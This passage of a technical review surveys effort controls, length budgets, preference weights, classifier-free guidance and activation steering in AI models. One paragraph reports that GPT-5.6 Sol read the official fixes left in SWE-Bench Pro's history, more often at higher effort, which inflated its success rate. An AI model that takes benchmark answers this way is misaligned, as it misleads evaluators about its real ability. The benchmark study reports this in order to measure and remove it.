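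### Whether values between the trained levels work

The formula gives a penalty for every effort number, but training applies it only at the chosen levels. DeepSeek says users can still pick values in between and get interpolated behaviour. Its public service offers low, high and max settings, which correspond to 50, 75 and 100.

The evidence for interpolation is a set of response curves from effort 25 to 100. Over that range, average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3%, using roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. Responses got longer on all eight. We would expect smooth curves if interpolation works. But DeepSeek's description of the method doesn't list the trained levels, so we can't tell which points were unseen. The curves also omit effort levels below 25, although the scale given in the prompt starts at 1.

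Even if length changes smoothly with effort, an effort setting halfway between two others may not give a length halfway between theirs. DeepSeek reports that settings from 60 to 80 use less than half the maximum length. If length rose in a straight line from 40% of the maximum at effort 25 to 100% at effort 100, it would be 68% at effort 60 and 84% at effort 80. Much of the increase therefore comes near the top of the scale.

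Accuracy follows the effort setting less closely than length does. DeepSeek tested the model as a coding agent on two benchmarks, each with three scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools). Token use rose with effort in all six combinations, but in most of them accuracy leveled off or dipped at intermediate settings.

The effort number enters as text, which is some reason for caution. Sethi and colleagues' small image generators interpolated much worse when the number was given in a sentence than when the network received it directly. A large language model has read far more text about numbers, which probably helps. DeepSeek could easily test this by training on 25, 50, 75 and 100, then reporting the results at 37 and 62 separately.

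### Token budgets and relative effort

An effort of 60 has no correct length, so it is hard to say how far a model misses it. Requests for a specific number of tokens are easier to check. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems that ended with an instruction to think for n tokens. They drew n at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward for the exact-length version was

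1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.0003 · |n − actual length|.

Missing the target length by 1,000 tokens reduces L1's reward by 0.3 points. Training ran for 700 steps with a batch size of 128, so it drew about 90,000 targets, or about 23 for each possible length. An unseen length within the training range would be within a few tokens of a trained one, so L1 hardly has to interpolate.

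Aggarwal and Welleck tested target lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. On maths, the average length was within about 3% of the request. Individual responses missed by more, with a root-mean-square error of 18%, but the long and short ones cancelled out in the average. Another 500 training steps reduced the root-mean-square error to 10%.

Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, point out that a user has to know how hard a problem is to choose a sensible token budget. Their model takes a percentage of effort instead. During training it attempts each problem 16 times, and a correct answer earns a reward only if its length is below

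r · 2.5 · (average length of the correct attempts),

where r is the requested effort, from 0.2 to 1. If the correct attempts average 4,000 tokens, the limit is 2,000 tokens at 20% effort and 10,000 at 100%. As the model finds shorter solutions, the limit falls too.

The percentage doesn't directly match the length, so Kleinman and colleagues calibrated it after training. They measured the length at each setting on 45 problems, relative to the length at full effort, and used these measurements to convert a desired percentage into a value of r. On other maths problems, the relative length then differed from the requested percentage by 11% on average.

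| Model | Trained settings | Tested settings | Typical error on maths | Error measured beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Some levels from 1 to 100 | 25 to 100 | No exact target | No |
| L1 | 100 to 4,000 tokens | 512 to 3,600 tokens | 3% (average length) | No |
| e1 | 20% to 100% effort | 20% to 100% effort | 11% (relative length) | No |

These measurements didn't test L1 or e1 beyond their trained ranges. L1 would have been simple to test, because the evaluation allowed about 8,000 tokens, enough for a request of 6,000. Aggarwal and Welleck compared the words used in outputs of 512 and 4,096 tokens, but they didn't measure how accurately the model followed requests above 4,000.

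Another version, L1-Max, treats the target length as an upper limit, so it is good for its output length to level off when the limit is very high. If a user allows 10,000 tokens and the problem takes 2,000, stopping at 2,000 satisfies the request.

Both papers also tested the models on subjects outside maths, but with familiar control settings. L1's average length error rose from 3% on maths to 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge, where the largest errors came from requests for long responses. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that long reasoning is mostly unnecessary for those questions. For e1, length and accuracy still rose overall with effort on law-school admission, science and general-knowledge questions. These results show that a control can transfer to new subjects, sometimes with a large error, but they don't show what happens at 6,000 tokens or 150% effort.

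Including the setting in the reward doesn't guarantee that the model will respond to it. Kleinman and colleagues tried a simpler length penalty of λ/p per token, where p was the number of points, from 1 to 5, that the prompt offered for a correct answer. With λ = 0.0001, the penalty for a 5,000-token answer was 0.5 at p = 1 and 0.1 at p = 5, but the trained model's answers were about the same length at every p. With λ ten times larger, the model did respond to p, but all its answers became short, averaging under 2,000 tokens on every dataset.

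### When more effort solves different tasks

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, October 2026) studied the effort settings that developers already offer. It reported results for eight models on four benchmarks, which covered competition maths, graduate-level science questions, command-line tasks and software repairs. The settings had names such as low, high and max, and some models also had a setting that turned reasoning off.

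The models usually solved more tasks at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49.4% of the tasks at low effort and 70.8% at its highest tested setting. But three of the eight models did best below their top setting. Kimi K3, for example, solved 77.5% at low, 80.9% at high and 73.0% at max.

The totals also don't show which tasks a model gains or loses. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high effort, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. On the science questions, Inkling's total rose by 16 from low to medium effort, but at medium it failed all four attempts on five questions that it had answered correctly at least once at low effort.

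Chance alone would produce many of these losses, because each model attempted each Terminal-Bench task only once per setting. A model with an 80% chance of solving each task at both settings would be expected to lose about 14 of the 89 tasks and gain about 14 others. Sun and colleagues checked another software benchmark with four runs per task and found losses at rates comparable to chance. The results therefore don't show that more reasoning makes particular tasks harder, but a user who raises the effort still can't assume that every previous success will be repeated.

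Effort also changed how the models worked. The original software-repair benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, left each project's later history in the test environment, where an agent could find the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read this fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort, and its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1% of tasks at both settings. Much of the original gain therefore probably came from reading the fix, although 44 tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit from effort.

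Turning reasoning off could increase the total work. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made an average of 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much. The control limited the reasoning in each call but not the number of calls. An agent's response curve should therefore cover the whole run, not just the length of one response.

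When answers can be checked reliably, Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest after a failure. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17% compared with always using the highest tested effort. Part of the improvement comes from having a second attempt. On the benchmark with four runs per task, two attempts at high effort succeeded slightly more often than one at low effort and one at high effort (79.9% against 76.8%), but cost about 60% more.

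### Preference weights

Some language models take several settings at once, one for each objective, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. A separate reward model scores each objective. Because the objectives can conflict, the user supplies weights w₁, …, w_M that are at least zero and add up to 1. The usual training objective is the weighted sum

J_w = w₁ · J₁ + … + w_M · J_M,

where J_m is the average reward on objective m. The aim is to cover the Pareto front, the set of results in which no objective can improve without making another worse.

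Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the weights into the prompt as percentages, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Because the weights must add up to 1, a user can't validly set every objective to its maximum. The most extreme requests are the vertices, where one objective has all the weight and the others don't affect the weighted sum. A model trained with a weight of 1 for humour and 0 for helpfulness isn't rewarded for being helpful, even when it could be helpful without making the joke worse.

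A weighted sum can also make behaviour change abruptly between the vertices. In an example from He and colleagues, a simulated fisherman has 200 steps to divide between catching fish and gathering wood. Each step succeeds half the time, so the two totals add up to 100 on average, however the steps are divided. If wood has a weight of 0.6, gathering only wood scores 60, while an even split scores 50. The best policy therefore gathers only wood when wood's weight is above 0.5 and catches only fish when it is below 0.5. Changing the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the behaviour, even for a perfect optimiser.

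To avoid this, He and colleagues add a second training term that penalises the model when its average normalised rewards differ too much from the requested weights. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, they measured control with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the results are in exactly the requested order and about 0 when the order is unrelated. Tau was 0.96 with both terms and 0.56 with the weighted sum alone.

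### Why every request can be an interpolation and still fail

He and colleagues trained their main two-objective models on eleven weightings: (0, 1), (0.1, 0.9) and so on up to (1, 0). They argue that including the vertices, (0, 1) and (1, 0), makes every valid request an interpolation. Any valid weighting is a weighted average of these two, so it lies within the convex hull of the trained weightings. For example, (0.37, 0.63) is 0.37 times (1, 0) plus 0.63 times (0, 1).

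The geometry is correct, although it doesn't cover invalid requests that a user could type, such as "150% harmless". But being inside the hull doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Training on only the two vertices would give the same hull but no examples of how to balance the objectives, and the fisherman example shows that behaviour in between can change abruptly.

He and colleagues tested four random groups of unseen weightings on two pairs of objectives each, and in all eight cases the results were in exactly the requested order. However, the trained weights were spaced 0.1 apart, so no request could be more than 0.05 from a trained one. This dense coverage explains the success better than the fact that the requests fell inside the hull of the trained weights, because the hull would have been the same without dense coverage. The correct order also doesn't show that the rewards changed by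 the right amount.

Control was weaker with three objectives. He and colleagues tested eleven weightings, including the three vertices, the midpoints between them and the centre. Kendall's tau was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness. A tau of 0.51 means the model ordered about three quarters of the pairs correctly. All eleven requests were inside the hull of the vertices, so the weaker control can't be due to requests falling outside it. Dense coverage also requires more weightings as objectives are added, with steps of 0.1 giving 11 weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six.

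An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows more directly that training needs enough examples in the right parts of the weight range. They drew the training weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random weights that add up to 1. With two objectives and both of the distribution's parameters set to 5, most draws are near an even split. With both set to 0.5, draws cluster near the extremes, where one objective gets almost all the weight. Both versions can draw weights arbitrarily close to any valid request, but the first gives one objective a weight above 0.9 in only about 0.2% of draws, compared with 41% for the second.

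For harmlessness and helpfulness, training on weights near the centre was enough to produce a good range of trade-offs. For humour and helpfulness, the range collapsed under the same training distribution, and training on weights near the vertices restored it. The best distribution therefore depends on the objectives, and developers may not know which one to use before training.

### Training on the weights that the model handles worst

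Most methods that train a single model for all weightings maximise its average performance over a fixed distribution. A model with enough capacity could in principle do well everywhere, but in practice, improving its performance in a hard region that training rarely samples does little to raise the average.

Suppose that 2% of the training weights are in a hard region, and training could lead to either of two policies:

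| Policy | Score on ordinary weights | Score on hard weights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.788 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.778 |

A has the better average score, although it does much worse for users who choose the hard weights. If the objective were the worst score instead, B would be much better.

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, uses a version of the worst-case objective. Instead of fixing the distribution p of the training weights, it looks for a policy π that does well under the least favourable distribution in a set P:

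max over π of [ min over p in P of the average of J_w under p ].

In practice, P is the family of Dirichlet distributions, and training alternates between two updates:

1. The program draws weights from the current distribution, collects responses and scores them. If low scores tend to occur when the weight on humour is high, it increases the Dirichlet parameter for humour. It adjusts the other parameters in the same way and keeps them all within fixed limits.
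2. It draws new weights from the updated distribution and trains the model on them by reinforcement learning.

The distribution starts out uniform and moves towards the preference weights with the lowest scores. As the model improves on those, others can become the worst, and the distribution shifts again.

Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on two sets of conversations and a summarisation task, with up to three objectives. It produced the best range of trade-offs on most tasks, with the largest gains in the regions that a fixed distribution had covered poorly. Training took about nine GPU-hours, less than half of what any alternative needed.

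With two objectives, the method's Dirichlet distribution can concentrate near one point or near both ends, but not on two separate regions in the middle. The updates also respond to low scores, not to the gap between the current score and the best achievable one. So if two objectives conflict too strongly for any response to satisfy both, the method may spend much of its training on weights where little improvement is possible.

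### Going past the trained models in weight space

Developers can also combine separate models instead of training one model to read preference weights. Rewarded Soups, a 2023 method, trains one model for each objective and averages their parameters. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two models, a request for weights (w₁, w₂) uses

θ = w₁ · θ₁ + w₂ · θ₂.

This works to the extent that behaviour changes steadily along the line between the two models. In He and colleagues' experiments, the averaged models followed the requested order almost perfectly, with a Kendall's tau of 1.00 for humour and helpfulness and 0.96 for harmlessness and helpfulness. But they achieved worse trade-offs than the single model trained on many weightings. For humour and helpfulness, their results covered an area of 6.1 in reward space, compared with 14.2 for the single model.

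Extrapolation has a precise meaning in weight space: a coefficient above 1 for one model and below 0 for the other. Lee and colleagues describe a later method, Bone Soups, that trains its models on mixed preferences and can reach results beyond those of either model. Suppose one model trained on weights (0.8, 0.2) and the other on (0.2, 0.8). To match a request for (1, 0), their coefficients a and 1 − a must satisfy

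0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 1,

which gives a = 4/3. The combined model is then

θ = θ₁ + ⅓ · (θ₁ − θ₂),

so it lies past the first model by a third of the distance between the two. If the models had instead trained on (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the same request would need a = 3, which is two full distances past the first model.

An extreme setting given in a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the result depends on how the model generalizes to an unfamiliar number. If the setting is instead a coefficient that combines the weights of two models, an extreme value produces a new network that nobody has trained. The network's outputs change gradually with the coefficient at first, so a small step past a trained model is unlikely to do much harm. The safe distance depends on the two models, and developers have to measure it.

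## Turning a control up after training: guidance scale and steering strength

Developers can change a trained model's calculations while it runs, without changing its weights. The usual method is classifier-free guidance for image generators and activation steering for language models. Both methods take the difference between what the model computes with and without a wanted property, then multiply that difference by a number. Users can set this number as high as they like, but training covered only the setting that leaves the model's calculations unchanged.

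### How guidance works

With guidance, a diffusion model estimates the score, the direction towards more probable pictures, twice at each denoising step: once with the condition c, such as a prompt, and once without it. The sampler then follows

s(x) + w · [s(x | c) − s(x)],

where w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the two copies of s(x) cancel, and the model follows the prompt in the ordinary way. At w = 5 the difference made by the prompt counts five times. Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Angle Domain Guidance*, note that sampling without guidance often gives poor pictures, which is why the method exists.

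The aim is to sample from a sharpened distribution proportional to

p(x) · [p(x | c) / p(x)]^w,

which favours pictures that are much more likely with the prompt than without it.

Suppose one feature of a picture, say its redness, follows a bell curve with variance σ². The curve is centred at 0 for pictures in general and at μ for sunsets. The score of a bell curve is (centre − x)/σ², so the estimates with and without the prompt differ by μ/σ² everywhere. The guided score is

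−x/σ² + w · μ/σ² = (wμ − x)/σ²,

which belongs to a bell curve of the same width centred at wμ. If μ is 2 and σ is 1, real sunsets have an average redness of 2. A guidance scale of 7.5 gives pictures with an average of 15, thirteen standard deviations beyond the average sunset.

The shift can be much smaller when the widths differ. *Optimizing Hierarchical Image VAEs for Sample Quality* (2022) gives the formulas for this case. If the variance is σ_c² with the prompt and σ_u² without it, the sharpened distribution has

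variance V = 1 / [w/σ_c² − (w − 1)/σ_u²] and centre V · wμ/σ_c².

With σ_c² = 1 and σ_u² = 4, a guidance scale of w = 5 puts the centre at 1.25μ, and raising w further never moves it past 1.33μ. If the two variances are swapped, V is infinite at w = 4/3 and negative above that, so there is no sharpened distribution to sample from.

### Why samplers miss the sharpened distribution

Guidance sharpens distributions that already contain noise, but correct sampling requires sharpening first and then adding noise. The order matters here, as it does when adding the scores of two conditions. With the earlier variances of 1 and 4, and w = 5, sharpening first gives a variance of 0.25, and adding noise with a variance of 1 raises it to 1.25. Adding the noise first raises the original variances to 2 and 5, and sharpening then gives 0.59.

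These errors build up over the whole run. If both curves are centred at 0, the sharpened distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, but a deterministic sampler that starts from heavy noise ends with a standard deviation of about 0.06. *What does guidance do?* (2024) recounts that Bradley and Nakkiran proved a mismatch of this kind the same year. When the widths are equal, noise widens both curves by the same amount and the order doesn't matter, so the shift to wμ is exact.

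*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) points out that samplers also introduce error by starting from the same noise distribution for every prompt, when the correct starting distribution depends slightly on the prompt. The paper therefore tunes w to bring the samples' distribution close to the sharpened one, instead of assuming that the two already match.

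The pictures that fit a prompt usually form several clusters rather than a single bell curve. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived the exact output for a prompt whose clusters are equally wide and equally far from an overall centre. They treated the pictures made without the prompt as a single bell curve at that centre, as wide as one cluster. They chose this simple shape because real image generators make much poorer pictures without a prompt.

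In this setup, guidance moves each cluster w times as far from the centre. It would also multiply each cluster's standard deviation by √w if the starting noise were wider by the same factor. But the sampler starts from ordinary noise, so its results concentrate around the one picture it would make from zero noise. For example, at w = 3, clusters at −3 and 3 move to about −9 and 9, and each leans towards 0. Pfrommer and colleagues proved a limit on this concentration. They found both effects in large pretrained image models, as exaggerated features and a limited loss of variety.

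### Growing norms and oversaturated colours

At high guidance scales, images get garish colours and lose detail. Many image generators work on a latent, a compressed list of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels. Jin and colleagues generated images for 100 random captions with Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open image generator, and measured the norm (length) of the final latents. The norm grew with the guidance scale w, and latents with larger norms gave more saturated images.

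We can see why from the model's running estimate of the clean picture. Write x̂_c for the estimate with the prompt and x̂_u for the one without it. Guidance replaces x̂_c with

x̂_c + (w − 1) · Δ, where Δ = x̂_c − x̂_u.

If Δ points partly in the same direction as x̂_c, a larger w makes the estimate longer. In a related result, Jin and colleagues proved that for mixtures of equally wide bell curves, if a class lies on the outer edge of the data, guidance always moves its samples farther out than ordinary sampling from the same noise. Just beyond such a class is a zone where guidance moves samples towards less probable pictures, and this zone grows with w.

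*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one theoretical analysis in which high guidance pushed samples to the edge of a one-dimensional distribution, and another in which this effect vanished in high dimensions. We therefore can't tell from theory alone how strong this outward push is in a real image generator.

### Removing the part that only adds length

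The difference Δ has a part parallel to x̂_c, which changes only its length, and a part at right angles to it, which changes its direction. The parallel part is

(⟨Δ, x̂_c⟩ / ‖x̂_c‖²) · x̂_c.

Adaptive Projected Guidance (APG) keeps only a fraction η < 1 of the parallel part, in the notation of *CFG-Ctrl* (2026). If x̂_c = (10, 0) and x̂_u = (8, −1), then Δ = (2, 1), and plain guidance at w = 5 gives (18, 4), which has length 18.4. Removing the parallel part entirely gives (10, 4), which has length 10.8 and points farther from the direction of x̂_c.

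Jin and colleagues compared plain guidance, APG and their own method, Angle Domain Guidance (ADG), which rotates the estimate instead of extending it. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 with only ten network evaluations per picture. The table shows the average score from ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer.

| Guidance scale | Plain guidance | APG | ADG |
|---|---|---|---|
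| 2 | 0.711 | 0.651 | 0.727 |
| 4 | 0.835 | 0.910 | 0.928 |
| 6 | 0.586 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| 10 | −0.142 | 0.935 | 0.970 |
| 15 | −0.659 | 0.691 | 0.940 |

Plain guidance worked best near w = 4. By w = 10, even the match between picture and caption had worsened, though guidance is supposed to strengthen it. APG moved the best setting to between 6 and 10 and raised the best score from about 0.84 to 0.97.

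ADG stays stable at w = 15 partly because it caps the rotation at 60°. Once the rotation reaches that cap, raising w further changes little. Without the cap, the score at w = 8 fell from 0.970 to −0.782, even though the formula still bounds the norm of the estimate. Bounding the norm is therefore not enough, because strong guidance can also ruin a picture by turning the estimate too far.

Removing the parallel part helped less in *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (Razavi, Leng and Zheng, 2026), which used autoguidance. This related method replaces the unprompted estimate with one from a weaker, less trained copy of the model. The parallel part made up 50–60% of the norm of Δ. Pictures became oversaturated above a scale of about 2, and removing the parallel part raised the usable scale to 2.5–3. These numbers aren't comparable with those in the table, because a weaker copy differs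 from the full model in other ways than an unprompted model does.

APG can also make pictures slightly worse at ordinary settings. *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) compared APG with plain guidance on Stable Diffusion XL using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real pictures are more alike. At w = 5, APG scored 92.5 and plain guidance scored 91.4. At w = 15, APG did better, scoring 105.8 against 112.7. Between these two settings, colour saturation still rose from 0.30 to 0.36 with APG, compared with 0.31 to 0.39 with plain guidance, so the parallel part explains only some of the oversaturation.

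### Other causes of oversaturation

Song and Lai trace the oversaturation to smooth areas of the picture that change little from step to step. If guidance pushes such an area slightly towards white at every step, the small pushes add up, whereas pushes in alternating directions would largely cancel. Setting the slowly changing parts of the smooth signal to zero reduced the oversaturation, but removing fine detail did not help. On Stable Diffusion XL at w = 15, reducing the weight of the slowly changing parts lowered the FID to 94.2, much better than APG. Their explanation is compatible with growing norms, since pushes that add up in one direction also make the latent longer.

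The sampler's step size may matter too. *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (Zhang, 2026) analyses guidance as a numerical calculation and attributes oversaturation in a one-step sampler to the step being too large, not to the guided distribution. Changing one coefficient improved the FID in all nine comparisons with plain guidance, without extra computation. Some of the decline in the table above may therefore come from using only ten evaluations. When Jin and colleagues used 25 evaluations and a more accurate sampler at w = 8, plain guidance scored 0.399 and ADG 0.467, a much smaller gap. But they also switched to an older image model, so the sampler may not be why the gap shrank.

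*Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) recommends strong guidance early in sampling, when the sampler determines the overall layout, and weaker guidance near the end, when too much of it produces harsh, cartoonish detail.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Activation steering changes a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass along for each token. If h is the activation at some layer, the program replaces it with

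h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength.

The commonest way to compute v is to subtract one average from another. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, had a language model write 500 texts that expressed a concept such as joy. For comparison they used 500 texts that expressed its opposite, or 500 that the steered model wrote from an empty prompt. They ran all the texts through the model, recorded the activations at one layer and averaged them over each text. The steering vector is then

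v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it).

Another option is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, take the direction that best separates the sets and scale it by the distance between their averages along that direction. A strength of 1 then moves an activation by that distance. Without such scaling, the same α can move activations much further with one vector than with another.

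Developers can also train v directly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the approaches on Gemma-2-9B in *Why Steering Works*. On a test of psychopathic tendencies, the unsteered model gave the target answer 50% of the time. A vector computed as a difference of averages raised this to 53%, while trained vectors raised it to 97–99%. A weak response to steering may therefore be due to the vector rather than the model's inability to express the trait.

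### Why most words rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues developed a theory of how the output changes with α, using a simplified language model whose vocabulary divides neatly into concepts. Each word is more likely after text about its own concept than after other text, and the model has learned these probabilities exactly. It predicts the next word by multiplying h by a matrix, with no further layers.

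In this model, steering has a simple effect. For each word z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in texts with the concept minus its average log-probability in texts without it. Steering then gives

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(α · M(z)).

As steering strength increases, a word's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of all words, weighted by their current probabilities. But steering also makes high-M words more likely, which raises that average. Most words associated with the concept therefore eventually lose probability to words associated with it even more strongly.

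Suppose there are only three words: "joyful" with M = 2, "happy" with M = 1 and "table" with M = 0. The table shows their probabilities in percent.

| α | "joyful" | "happy" | "table" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 17 | 71 | 29 |
| 2 | 42 | 23 | 35 | 65 |
| 3 | 76 | 15 | 9 | 91 |
| 4 | 92 | 7 | 1 | 99 |

"Happy" peaks near α = 1.9 and then declines, even though it is a joy word. Only the word with the highest M keeps rising. The total for the concept follows an S-curve that flattens near 100%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that these patterns hold generally in their model, and that every word outside the target concept peaks before any word inside it. Where each word peaks depends on the prompt, so no single strength is best for every prompt.

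The probability of other concepts goes to zero as α grows, unless they include a word with the highest M of all. One passage of the paper describes some of these concepts as returning to their unsteered level, but this contradicts the paper's own formula.

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The measure here is cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. For small α, the loss rises by about

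½ · α² · (average variance of M),

so doubling a weak push quadruples its cost. There is no term in α alone because the unsteered model already has the lowest possible loss on its training data, and a small push in either direction can only raise it. This is a cost on average text. A steered model can still do better on a task that needs more of the concept.

### Why the prompt stops mattering

The simplified model leaves out normalisation, which real transformers apply before each block and again before predicting the next word. When αv is much larger than h, rescaling h + αv to a standard size leaves little of h.

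Suppose two prompts give the activations (0, 5) and (0, −5), and v is (1, 0). At α = 1, adding αv and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.20, 0.98) and (0.20, −0.98), which are easy to tell apart. At α = 100, it gives (1.00, 0.05) and (1.00, −0.05), so the difference between the prompts has almost disappeared.

Later layers can't restore the prompt's information. Each layer first normalises its input, so what it adds stays limited in size however large the steering strength α becomes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as α grows, the model's predictions approach those it would make from the normalised steering vector alone. The loss therefore stops rising at very high strengths, because the model gives nearly the same next-word probabilities after every prompt. Guided image generators fail differently, since the size of an image latent can keep growing, while normalisation keeps the size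 of a language model's activation fixed.

### Tests on eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with nine million parameters to a model with eight billion. They used twelve concepts, including joy, evil, mathematics and lying.

Of the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200, most rose in probability and then fell as α increased, and a few rose throughout. In the middle and later layers, these tokens usually fitted the concept. Steering towards joy, for example, favoured words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". In early layers, the tokens were less closely related to the concept.

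In all the models, the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped near α = 0 and flattened at large positive and negative steering strengths, as the theory predicts.

The S-curve was less consistent for the share of texts containing the concept. At each steering strength, another language model checked whether the concept was present in each of 32 completions for each of 12 prompts. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but those for hard concepts such as lying were messier than the one for joy. In some cases punctuation became the most likely output, so the share dipped.

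Some irregularities came from the judge. When a small model was steered towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of that early rise.

### How an S-curve and a rise and fall can both be right

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found instead that trait expression rose and then fell as steering strength increased, while coherence fell throughout. Only a minority of behaviours, mostly related to formatting, gained from stronger steering.

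The judges in the two studies assessed different things. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' study, any word linked to the concept counted, even in a text that made no sense, so "joyful" repeated fifty times would pass. Bas and Novak had their judge score from 0 to 100 how well a response showed the trait, with a separate rubric for each trait. A cheerful answer to a question needs more than cheerful words, so repeated words would probably score low.

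In the three-word example, the same probabilities can produce both the S-curve for joy words and the rise and fall for sensible text. Suppose a sensible two-word text needs one joy word and one ordinary word, in either order. At α = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the chance of drawing such a pair is 18%, 41%, 45%, 16% and 3%. Over the same range, the chance that any given word is a joy word rises from 10% to 99%. This explanation of the two curves is plausible but untested, because nobody has scored the same steered texts with both kinds of judge.

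Bas and Novak measured an average coherence of 49.3 out of 100 across all their steered responses, compared with about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that they prompted. We would expect relevance to fall if strong steering overwhelms the effect of the prompt.

The results also varied by type of behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting the same model. For misaligned traits such as deception, the two methods did about equally well. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Adding a direction may change a model's tone without retrieving the facts it needs to play a particular person.

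Developers would like to predict the best strength without running the model many times. The distance between the two sets of activations didn't help, as it had almost no correlation with trait expression across the 50 behaviours (−0.05). More example texts did help for a vegan persona, the behaviour that Bas and Novak examined in detail. Vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger sets could be used at higher strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then choosing the setting below it that gives the most of the concept for an acceptable loss.

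### Whether strong steering leaves the trained region

A common explanation for the loss of coherence is that strong steering produces activations that the later layers never learned to process. In training, those layers received only activations produced by real text, which fill a small part of the space of possible values. On this account, weak steering keeps activations close to that region, but they leave it as the steering gets stronger.

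Xu and colleagues turned this idea into formulas. They took pairs of answers to the same question, one showing a trait and one showing its opposite. Preference is the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the model gives the two answers. Utility is the log-odds of their combined probability, so it falls when the model moves away from both. For steering strength m, they assume

preference = (a · m + b) · D(m) + constant,
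utility = b′ · D(m) + constant.

D(m) stands for how well the later layers can still use the activation. On each side of zero it has the form

D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)²/L]^(−p),

where m₀ is the point at which the steered activation comes closest to the familiar region, L sets how soon the decline begins and p sets how steep it is. Near m₀, D is close to 1, so preference rises in a straight line. Farther out, D shrinks and the line bends.

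These formulas fitted the measured curves closely for two models and three sets of tasks, with R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.95 in most cases and never below 0.83. Similar curves also described small changes to the model's weights.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula can produce curves of many shapes. With m₀ = 0, L = 100 and a slope of 1, the term m · D(m) peaks at m = 10 if p is 1, levels off towards 10 if p is ½, and rises without limit if p is ¼. The full preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, which is plenty to fit a smooth curve with one or two bends. The main analysis also uses the fitted decline to infer how far the activations are from the familiar region, instead of measuring that distance directly. Utility can also fall while the model's answers remain sensible, because a model that writes a third sensible answer gives less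 probability to the two prepared ones.

Another possible explanation for the decline is that steering multiplies the odds of some words by a large factor. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has no unfamiliar region and no later layers that could mishandle an activation, yet steering still raises the loss and eventually reduces the output to a few words. In a real transformer, normalisation then removes the prompt's influence. Some of the incoherence under strong steering would therefore occur even if the later layers handled every activation perfectly.

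Limiting how much steering changes a model's activations preserves more of its abilities. Herbster and colleagues used steering to restore honesty and compassion in Llama-3.3-70B after a system prompt had told it to be dishonest or dismissive. Their methods leave a token's activation alone if it is already on the right side of a boundary along the steering direction. Otherwise they move it to a typical value for good examples or reflect it across the boundary.

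For example, suppose the boundary is 0 and good examples are typically at 3. A token at −2 needs a push of 5, and a token at 4 needs none. A fixed push of 5 would move the second token to 9, far beyond the usual range. All the methods largely restored the wanted trait, but fixed steering lowered scores the most on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following, and it made long conversations more repetitive. This fits both the idea of a familiar region and the simpler explanation, because leaving many tokens alone means less steering overall.

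### Following a curve to unseen levels

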